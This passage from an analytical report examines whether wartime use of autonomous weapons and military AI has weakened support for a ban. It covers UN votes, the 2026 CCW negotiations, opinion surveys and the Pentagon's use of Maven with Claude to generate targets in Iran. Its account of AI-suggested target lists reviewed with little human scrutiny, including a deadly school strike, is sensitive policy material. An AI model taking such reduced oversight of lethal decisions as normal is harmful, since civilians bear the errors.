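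| Government | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | For or absent |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| Ukraine | For or absent | For or absent |

The American reversal is the most important change. In 2023 the American delegate supported the resolution but said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. She preferred to work from draft articles on how existing law applied, which the United States had written with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain. A government with that position could vote against the 2025 resolution without changing its mind, because the new wording pointed towards negotiations.

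The wording does not explain everything, though. The Assembly also votes on a separate resolution about military AI in general. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for it in 2024 and against a similar text in 2025. The Dutch delegate who introduced the 2025 text said its main addition was three days of informal talks in Geneva (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The American delegation objected that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This objection is about who should govern AI and does not mention any weapon in service. Klare connects it with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. Trump's taking office between the two votes is a simpler explanation for the change than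 any battlefield event.

Russia's reasons have hardly changed. In November 2023 it opposed any binding treaty or moratorium, said that existing law was enough, and insisted that the CCW was the only suitable forum. It also argued that autonomous weapons could perform tasks more efficiently than human operators and make fewer errors. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says they can show "much greater effectiveness than human operators". The word "much" may reflect a change of view or a translator's choice. A year after that statement, Russia made the same point about military AI and called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks. Russia did not cite the war in Ukraine in any of the three statements. Its evidence in 2023 was a number of presentations at earlier talks in Geneva, which it said showed the weapons'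 value for defence and against terrorism and mines.

So Russia had adopted its full position before Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in large numbers, and about two and a half years before the tests in Zaporizhzhia. Like the leading air powers of 1907, it resisted a ban before it depended on the weapon.

Israel fits the deployment explanation better. It moved from abstention to opposition during a war in Gaza in which its forces used AI extensively. But its vote has at least two other plausible causes. Israel may have been aligning itself with the United States, with which it also voted against the military AI resolution in 2025, or it may have objected to the wording on autonomous weapons, which had become more demanding. Israel had also operated highly automated air defences for years before 2023, when it only abstained.

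India moved the other way. In 2023 it was one of five states to vote against the resolution, with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, but in December 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained. China abstained both times, so its votes don't show whether growing military use of AI has changed its position.

Ukraine should be the best test of whether relying on drones turns a government against a ban, because no other government depends on them so heavily. It neither opposed nor abstained in either of these votes. It is willing to withhold support from a ban that would restrict how it fights, since it abstained in November 2023 on the treaty banning cluster munitions while its forces were using them. But a non-binding resolution does not restrict Ukraine, and it may have hesitated between the two votes. Ukraine also has less military reason to object, because soldiers choose the targets for most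 of its drones, which would remain legal under the main proposals.

Poland did not oppose or abstain in 2023, but it abstained in December 2025, after announcing that it would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. If the two decisions have the same cause, Poland abstained to keep the option of using autonomous weapons because it feels threatened by Russia. The abstention would then be an effect of the war, and perhaps of Russian drones, but it would not show that Poland's own forces had come to depend on autonomous weapons.

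### The September 2026 text

The Geneva talks centred on a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group, had been revising from session to session since 2024. It covered what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how the laws of war apply, which weapons to prohibit or restrict, and who answers for mistakes. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from this draft. By 4 September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

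The next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a final version. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, described it as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. States had argued about the definition for more than a decade, so their agreement counts against the idea that wide use makes it impossible to define these weapons, although they reached it by leaving a great deal out of the text.

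The Washington Post reconstructed the last day of the talks from documents and three people familiar with them. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarise its account. American and Russian diplomats worked on the document behind closed doors for about 15 hours. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other countries sent, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. IANS also reports further deletions that Human Rights Watch identified.

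| What the United States and Russia had removed | Would it restrict systems already in use? |
|---|---|
| A requirement that people check targets identified by AI before an attack | Yes, including target-identification software |
| A requirement that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" | Probably, if the software makes many errors |
| References to explaining and tracing how a system reached a decision | Probably, for systems that keep no usable record |
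| References to design and development | Mainly future weapons |
| A duty to take ethical considerations into account | Only indirectly |
| References to international law in general, leaving only the laws of war | Mainly uses outside war, such as policing |

The final text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't operate within the laws of war.

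The deleted check on targets is the best candidate in the record for a change caused by deployment. According to the Post, American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Verifying every target properly would take many more people or more time. The Pentagon was also revising its directive on autonomy at the time. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that the American team included Pentagon representatives and lawyers "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy".

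The inference has gaps. Coyle was describing an opponent's motives, and neither government answered the Post's questions. The published accounts attribute the deletions to both delegations without specifying which wanted each one. If only Russia objected to the check on targets, the American use of AI in Iran would not explain its deletion. The clause also concerned military AI that proposes targets, so even clear evidence that deployment led to the deletion would apply more to planning software than to drones that attack on their own.

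The Russian and American delegations also removed the ethical duty and narrowed the legal framework, changes they had wanted for at least three years, since before the recent surge in use. In 2023 Russia objected to an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics, and the American draft articles covered only the laws of war.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, so the parties had to decide what would follow. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

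Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that nearly 100 of the 128 countries taking part, about three-quarters, wanted binding negotiations. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

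The conference began badly when Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Løvold followed the wording as it weakened over the last days.

| When | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Starting point, with majority support |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the legal form in dispute |
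| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" | Binding status no longer certain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Question of binding force postponed |
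| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiating usually means bargaining over commitments that states intend to accept, whereas elaborating an instrument means working on a document whose purpose they can settle later. The instrument's legal status is therefore undecided. It could become a binding protocol only if a later CCW meeting agrees, and any party could object then too. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise noted that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said that states would draft the instrument over the next two years, so they will have to settle what they are drafting at meetings in 2027 before they can finish in 2028.

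Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the majority had given up on a binding text. Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. Løvold reports this from conversations in the corridors, so it may be a bargaining tactic or a rumour. Either way, Russia had openly stated the same position in 2023. The United States also worked to weaken the text and shares responsibility for the result.

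### Deadlock before the drones

The talks had stalled well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By 2018 the expert group's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, could sort the proposals into a binding treaty, a political declaration and a clarification of existing law. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but it could not agree on which kind of document to write. In November 2026, after seven more years of war and drone development, the parties were still arguing at half past three in the morning over largely the same disagreement, in different terms.

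Kmentt thinks the choice of forum contributed to the deadlock from the start. States put the subject in the CCW in 2016 partly because a few knew that its working methods could be used to block progress. He says Russia used procedure to delay discussion, while other states developing the weapons showed little interest in a treaty. But he also calls the procedural barriers "excuses for political choices". States that wanted a treaty could have left the CCW, as they did over mines and cluster munitions. Many Western governments hesitate to do so because they fear rules that would bind them but not their rivals.

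Under a consensus rule, the outcome depends on the least willing party, so it is very weak evidence of what the others want. If battlefield use had persuaded 50 governments to support a treaty and turned 20 against it, the conference would have ended the same way as if no government had changed its position, because Russia would have objected either way. The failure in November is therefore almost useless as evidence of how deployment has affected support for a treaty, although headlines often present it as a sign that the chance to prohibit autonomous weapons is closing.

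The growth in support, from 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, deserves more weight. Austria had also gathered 70 states behind a joint statement in 2022, but the statement called only for them to consider the subject more intensively. Campaigners had been calling for a treaty since 2012, so Deen goes too far in writing that the growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa "has triggered a call for a treaty". If that were right, use would have created demand for a ban, which is the opposite of lock-in. The deadline at the end of 2026 gave undecided governments another reason to declare their positions. Even so, nothing suggests that the majority lost interest in a prohibition as the weapons spread.

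It is harder to separate the drones' effect on the talks from the war's. The 2022 invasion gave both armies a reason to automate, and it also wrecked relations between Russia and the states that would have to trust it to keep a treaty. Kmentt names mistrust and geopolitical tension as the main reasons for the slow progress. A war fought entirely with artillery might have damaged the talks almost as much. Nobody can tell from four years of votes how much of the mistrust comes from what Russian drones can do and how much from the invasion itself.

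In a separate vote in December 2025, the Assembly demanded that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Nine states voted against, among them the United States, Russia, Britain and France, and 44 abstained. Opposition was much wider than on autonomous weapons, although no army has fought with AI in command of nuclear weapons. Military powers evidently resist limits even on uses they have not tried in war. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear resolutions regularly divide the Assembly, whether or not they concern AI.

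Interviews by Blanchard and Goussac suggest the same conclusion. Blanchard and Goussac group what governments weigh under nine headings, including the scope of a state's obligations, the timing, the legitimacy of the process, and the geopolitical and domestic context, but none specifically for dependence on weapons already in service. Such dependence could still be a factor under "domestic context", which would include a defence ministry's wishes, and diplomats may prefer to talk about process rather than their armies' plans.

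The votes also can't show whether drone use has made a government that already opposes a treaty less likely to change its position. If Russia's commanders have come to depend on self-targeting drones since the summer of 2026, Russia will still vote as it did in 2023, even though a later Russian government would be less likely to reverse the policy. Israel's move to opposition, Poland's abstention and the deleted check on targets may be signs that deployment has influenced votes and drafts, but each has at least one other explanation, and India's vote is evidence against such an effect.

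### From a full ban to prohibitions and restrictions

Supporters of new rules have lowered their demands since the debate began. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard called for a treaty against the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. Most governments that want a treaty now support the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. This might be a concession to armies that had fielded the weapons in the meantime.

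The war in Ukraine cannot have started the change, which was under way before the invasion. Blanchard and Goussac trace the growth in support for two tiers to the years when the expert group was looking for a framework, after its early work on principles. The ICRC published its own two-tier position in May 2021, nine months before the invasion. The approach is also common in arms control, so diplomats did not need the example of new weapons to propose it.

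Older systems are more likely to have influenced the two-tier approach, since a total ban would have covered automatic air defences, some of which even campaigners had accepted by 2020. A two-tier treaty can allow these defences while still forbidding weapons that hunt people. To that extent the approach does accommodate weapons armies already owned, but those were missile defences from the 1980s. Accommodating them may have kept a narrower prohibition possible for longer, much as the exceptions in the cluster-munitions treaty made agreement easier.

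What the first tier prohibits matters more than the number of tiers, because a two-tier treaty could still prohibit almost nothing new. In 2023, Egypt wanted two tiers, with all fully autonomous weapons in the prohibited one. The September 2026 text restricts only systems that can't operate within the laws of war. Those laws already forbid such systems, so the text adds little unless states also agree on which systems those are. By the Friday of the November conference, delegates were discussing a protocol that would mainly codify existing law.

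Russia and the United States already favoured existing law over new prohibitions before the recent spread of drones, so this narrowing also has an older cause. Kmentt judged that the November 2024 draft did not deal effectively with weapons that target people. That was almost two years before a Ukrainian adviser reported that Russian drones could recognise a soldier by his weapon.

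## Surveys and experiments: whether rivals' use makes autonomy acceptable

UN votes can't show whether the spread of drones changed anyone's mind, because too much else changed between 2023 and 2026. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly giving some people an extra piece of information, such as news that a rival is building autonomous weapons, and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Any difference too large to be chance comes from that information. Most of the experiments on autonomous weapons have surveyed ordinary Americans.

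### When rivals have the weapons

The first pollsters to ask about autonomous weapons gave respondents no context. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, she wrote that about 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 53 per cent backed the campaign to ban them.

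Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania asked a version of Carpenter's question with context added. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a later article in the Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him making the stronger claim that people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology.

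Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that respondents who have just heard a reason to want autonomous weapons may not be reporting what their conscience tells them. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. The responses are still useful for judging whether rivals' use could close the chance for a ban, because they show how far such reasons can push opinion.

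*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. In it, 39 per cent supported American development of autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48 per cent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent. The 14-point rise in overall support is far more than sampling error could explain. But Gallup appears to have asked everyone both questions instead of dividing people at random, and a follow-up question that supplies a reason can also hint at the expected answer.

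In the experiment most directly relevant to prohibition, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (*AI on the Battlefield?*, 2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This information increased support for the weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

Allies' programmes had an effect even though nobody needs to arm against an ally. Some people may take other countries' development as a sign that the weapons are useful or normal, much as the argument that practice sets norms would predict. The finding of no effect on support for limits is less secure, because if the researchers divided the sample into three equal groups, they could easily have missed a shift of less than about five percentage points.

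Still, the two results are compatible, because people can want their own country to keep up with its rivals and also want a treaty that would stop all of them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 74 per cent of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, even after considering the case against one. In the University of Maryland's account of the survey, 60 to 64 per cent found each opposing argument convincing, including the argument that limits could give enemies an advantage. The arguments for a treaty convinced 74 to 81 per cent. However, the proposal included a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban, so respondents did not have to worry much about cheating, the problem governments find hardest.

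### When the weapons make fewer mistakes

Use could also change opinion by showing that the weapons work. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this on 999 Americans in June 2022. Everyone read about a UN-backed force in Nigeria that had found a suspected insurgent training camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot would choose the target or one whose software would. Different groups read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then said which drone they preferred.

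| What the group read about the risk to civilians | Odds of preferring the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | p-value | Approximate share preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | 0.034 | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | Below 0.001 | 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times | 0.31 | 66% |

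The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect. The last three percentages are calculated from the odds ratios. For example, a 7 per cent share means odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Doubling the odds gives 0.151, which converts back to a share of 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or about 13 per cent. With around 200 people in each group, the 61 per cent figure could be off by about seven points either way.

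Most people dropped their objection once the autonomous drone was modestly safer for civilians. Making it much safer persuaded few others, if any. Roughly a third still wanted a human pilot, even though they had read that the pilot would be much more likely to hit the wrong people. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that a ban may not last if the weapons prove more accurate than people, but they think regulation is still worthwhile because the technology may never become that accurate.

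Other common objections had less influence. Telling a fifth group that both drones carried equal risk and that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. People who worried more about human dignity tended to prefer the piloted drone, but many of them set that worry aside when the autonomous drone was safer.

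The rise from 7 to 61 per cent isn't comparable with Gallup's 14 points. Gallup asked whether the United States should develop a type of weapon. The drone experiment asked people to choose between two ways to carry out a strike, one of which would kill fewer civilians, an option most people would find hard to refuse. It also stated the risks as facts. In a real war, the public would hear figures from the army that bought the weapon, and those may be as wrong as the official figures for the Patriot were.

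Nobody in the experiment was told that the autonomous drone made more mistakes, but this probably wouldn't have mattered much, because people already assume it does. In another survey by the same researchers, 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. With support at 7 per cent, bad news from the battlefield could lower it only slightly, while good news could raise it a great deal. An accident like the one in Zaporizhzhia would therefore mostly confirm what people believe. It might still make them care more about the subject, which a question about preferences doesn't measure.

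*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later study by Rosendorf, Smetana, Anja Dahlmann and colleagues, extended the test to compare the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Facing an aggressor may therefore not be enough to make people accept autonomous weapons, although the experiment did not test responses to an aggressor that has such weapons itself.

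### People closer to war

Officers' opinions may matter more than the public's, because governments consult their armed forces about which weapons to give up, but there is little evidence of what officers think. Carpenter found that a majority of the military personnel in her 2013 survey opposed autonomous weapons, but a sample of 1,000 Americans contains few of them. Experiments on American officers suggest that moral beliefs, education and worry about an AI arms race influence their attitudes. The influence of that worry fits the security dilemma, but it doesn't show that an officer who feared an arms race would oppose a treaty to stop one.

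Resnick Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, studies how militaries behave when software advises them. A survey experiment tests for automation bias, the over-reliance on software that can turn human approval into a formality.

Among countries near Russia, Finland has the most recent data. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including 1,000 in Finland. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Respondents may have rated it more favourably because it was described as a defence system.

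Finns who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Each additional point of trust in Russia was associated with 0.05 points less support across the six uses, with a 95 per cent interval from just above zero to 0.10. The difference in support between people with complete trust and people with complete distrust would be about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. The estimates for Italy and Spain were the same size, although neither country borders Russia. Differences between countries made up only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. These are correlations, so they can't show that fear of Russia causes support for military AI.

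This gives little sign that living beside Russia produces a distinct view of military AI, even in a country that has just left the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland was also close to the average in 2018, when Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* put opposition to autonomous weapons at 62 per cent there and 61 per cent overall. That survey preceded the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so repeating the question in Poland would be a simple way to look for a change.

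The nine-country survey did not include Ukrainians, who would be the most informative people to ask. They could say whether they accept such weapons after years of drone attacks, and whether they would give them up if Russia did. Their answers might differ sharply from those of people who know the war only from the news.

### Polls on forbidding kinds of AI

Most Americans still want a person to decide when to kill. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In March, ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI rules, found that 73 per cent favoured requiring human approval before a military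 AI system can kill, and 12 per cent opposed it.

Respondents to the Morning Consult poll also combined restraint with fear of rivals. Only 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent wanted research without deployment and 13 per cent opposed even research. Yet 71 per cent agreed that the United States should research and develop the weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. Many Americans seem to want to be able to build autonomous weapons without fielding them. A ban on use could allow that, but every country would then be able to break the ban quickly.

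Pollsters rarely ask about particular red lines for civilian AI. They ask about stopping or slowing development, and the answers depend on the choices offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found just under two-thirds of Americans in favour of an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options. Only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The gap between the first two polls is probably mainly due to Quinnipiac offering a milder alternative, so it is poor evidence that support for a prohibition fell between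 them.

Quinnipiac also found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Standards are easier to support than a ban because supporters don't have to specify what would be lost. Neither figure shows how people would respond to a ban on self-replicating agents.

### Whether heavier users want fewer prohibitions

If using AI makes people more accepting of it, those who use it most should be the least keen on banning any of it. Some evidence is consistent with this. Vigers and Lall found AI users more optimistic than non-users about AI's effect on national security. Jungherr and colleagues found that belief in AI's benefits to society predicted support for military AI better than anything else they measured, including attitudes to military force. It also best predicted support for the fully autonomous system.

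But people can believe AI is beneficial without using it, and those who already like AI are more likely to take it up. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared American opinion in 2018 and 2020 on autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. People familiar with AI were more supportive of every application except weapons, and opposition to military uses grew slightly between the two years. So acceptance of civilian AI may not carry over to weapons.

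Changes over time also count against a simple link between using AI and accepting it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June, found that AI use had risen significantly in a year while trust stayed low and largely unchanged. Optimism about the economy and jobs fell. None of these studies asked whether heavy users would forbid fewer things, so they test the link only indirectly.

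### From public opinion to government policy

These experiments may exaggerate how strongly the public would react to a real event. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, criticised similar research on nuclear weapons for using invented scenarios "stripped of real political stakes and context". In a real dispute over autonomous weapons, people would hear party leaders, generals and campaigners argue, and many would follow the side they already trusted. Many people have hardly thought about the subject. In February 2026, 56 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models.

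Ministers and diplomats also face a different choice from survey respondents. They have classified assessments of what rivals can do, and they have to deal with the consequences for budgets and alliances. An experiment can show that news of a rival's weapons makes voters more tolerant of building similar ones. That tolerance would make it easier for a government to refuse a ban, but the experiment doesn't show that the government would otherwise have accepted one.

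So far public opinion has had no visible effect on the main opponents of a treaty. Ipsos polls commissioned for the campaign found 56 per cent opposed to autonomous weapons in 2017 and 61 per cent in 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports 62 per cent in the December 2020 poll. The number of countries polled rose from 23 to 28, so part of the increase may come from the new ones. The 2018 poll found majorities against the weapons in Russia (59 per cent), the United States (52 per cent) and China (60 per cent), according to Amnesty International (2019), which called the states blocking a ban "totally out of step with public opinion".

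Government votes continued to differ from public opinion. Russia still opposed the UN resolution in 2025, and the United States turned against it while most Americans wanted human control. In India, half of those polled in 2018 supported the weapons and 37 per cent opposed them, yet India had stopped voting against the resolution by 2025. Public opinion could still matter in a democracy if a scandal made autonomous weapons an election issue, but a government has little reason to change its vote over a preference that few voters act on.

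## Adoption data: military AI and AI agents in firms

Targeting officers, Pentagon clerks and a quarter of American workplaces now use AI, but most of these adoption figures count uses that nobody proposes to forbid. For example, a count of military AI users would include both an officer who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo and one who uses it to pick bombing targets. An adoption figure is relevant to whether a red line is still possible only if it counts the use or behaviour that the line would forbid.

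### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That September, The Washington Post reported that American forces had used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an officer uses it. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and written intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models search the pictures and mark possible targets with a yellow box. The officer checks the label and selects the target, and Maven compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

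Language models such as Claude answer officers' questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven and Claude together can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance.

So the statement that Claude identified nearly 1,000 targets may give it too much credit. In March the Post wrote that the military used Maven, with Claude embedded in it, to strike 1,000 targets (reprinted in The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). The Decoder, summarising the Post's coverage, wrote that the system suggested hundreds of targets. Officers had presumably listed many Iranian bases long before the war. None of these accounts states how many targets the software found first or how many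 of its suggestions officers rejected.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to these strikes if officers really did choose the targets. The clause that American and Russian diplomats removed from the Geneva text in September would have applied, because it required people to check targets identified by AI. Klare writes that officers supposedly review every target already.

Checking targets carefully may take less staff time than the speed of the campaign suggests. If one officer spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Two officers spending an hour each would need 250 shifts. More than 100,000 people use Maven, so there are enough people for either check, and officers can check fixed sites weeks before a war starts. The pace also fell after the first day, and the average over the first 38 days was about 340 targets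 a day. Compulsory checks would hinder attacks far more when the target is a missile launcher that drives away within minutes. Reliance on Maven therefore gives armed forces a good reason to resist compulsory checks on urgent targets, but a much weaker reason to resist them on planned targets.

On the first day, an American cruise missile also hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, causing the kind of harm that can lead to a reactive ban. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while Klare puts them at over 170. The school had once been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound, until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

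Klare says AI's role in the strike is unclear. He reports that a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show the building's civilian use, and that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations could be right. Outdated maps are an old problem, but a faster process leaves people less time to notice them. A half-hour check might have caught the wall, which had been visible from space for about ten years.

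Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes it. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. If he is right, a red line about who chooses the target would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Speed did not win the war either. By July the American commander had reportedly run short of targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Poison gas became easier to give up once armies had learned that it did not decide battles, but the Pentagon has responded to the Iran war by using Maven more.

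### How far the Pentagon relies on AI

Maven had over 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites later figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The Iran war took place between those two dates. The number of users has doubled about every six to eight months. In October the Marine Corps moved to give more of its people access to Maven under a wider licence, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

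Staffing is a better sign of dependence than the number of accounts. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell had relied on more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, so the reduction in staff would probably be smaller in wartime. But an army that reassigns even half of those 2,000 people can't quickly get them back, as the US Army discovered when it cut back training for its Patriot crews.

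The Pentagon is also giving up its alternatives to Maven. Its AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

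These are the conditions for lock-in, and the evidence is stronger here than for drones that choose their own targets. But the Pentagon is locked into Maven, a planning platform, and nobody at the Geneva talks proposed banning such platforms. The Pentagon could keep Maven and still accept a rule that people must check each target.

The Pentagon's own 2023 directive makes it less likely that reliance on Maven explains the deletion in Geneva. It contained several provisions like the ones the diplomats removed, including human judgement in verifying autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) cites the Post for this in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"). American forces had adopted Maven and fought in Iran while that directive was in force, which suggests that Washington objected to an international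 rule more than to the practice. However, President Trump had ordered a new directive in June, and the Pentagon had not published it by late September, so officials may have meant to drop the same provisions at home.

Most military use of AI is more routine than targeting. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, helps Pentagon staff with back-office work and other tasks. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, is hard to reconcile with this because its weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. The two officials may have been counting different things. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave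 nearly all of this use unaffected.

The concern is that habits formed using AI in the office carry over to military operations. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says that AI tools become normal as they spread through office and operational systems, with a risk that speed displaces human consideration. This applies Bode and Huelss's argument about practice and norms to software that does not fire weapons. User counts can't show whether the habits carry over. A better test would be whether officers who use chatbots every day reject fewer of Maven's suggestions than officers who don't.

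### Money for autonomy

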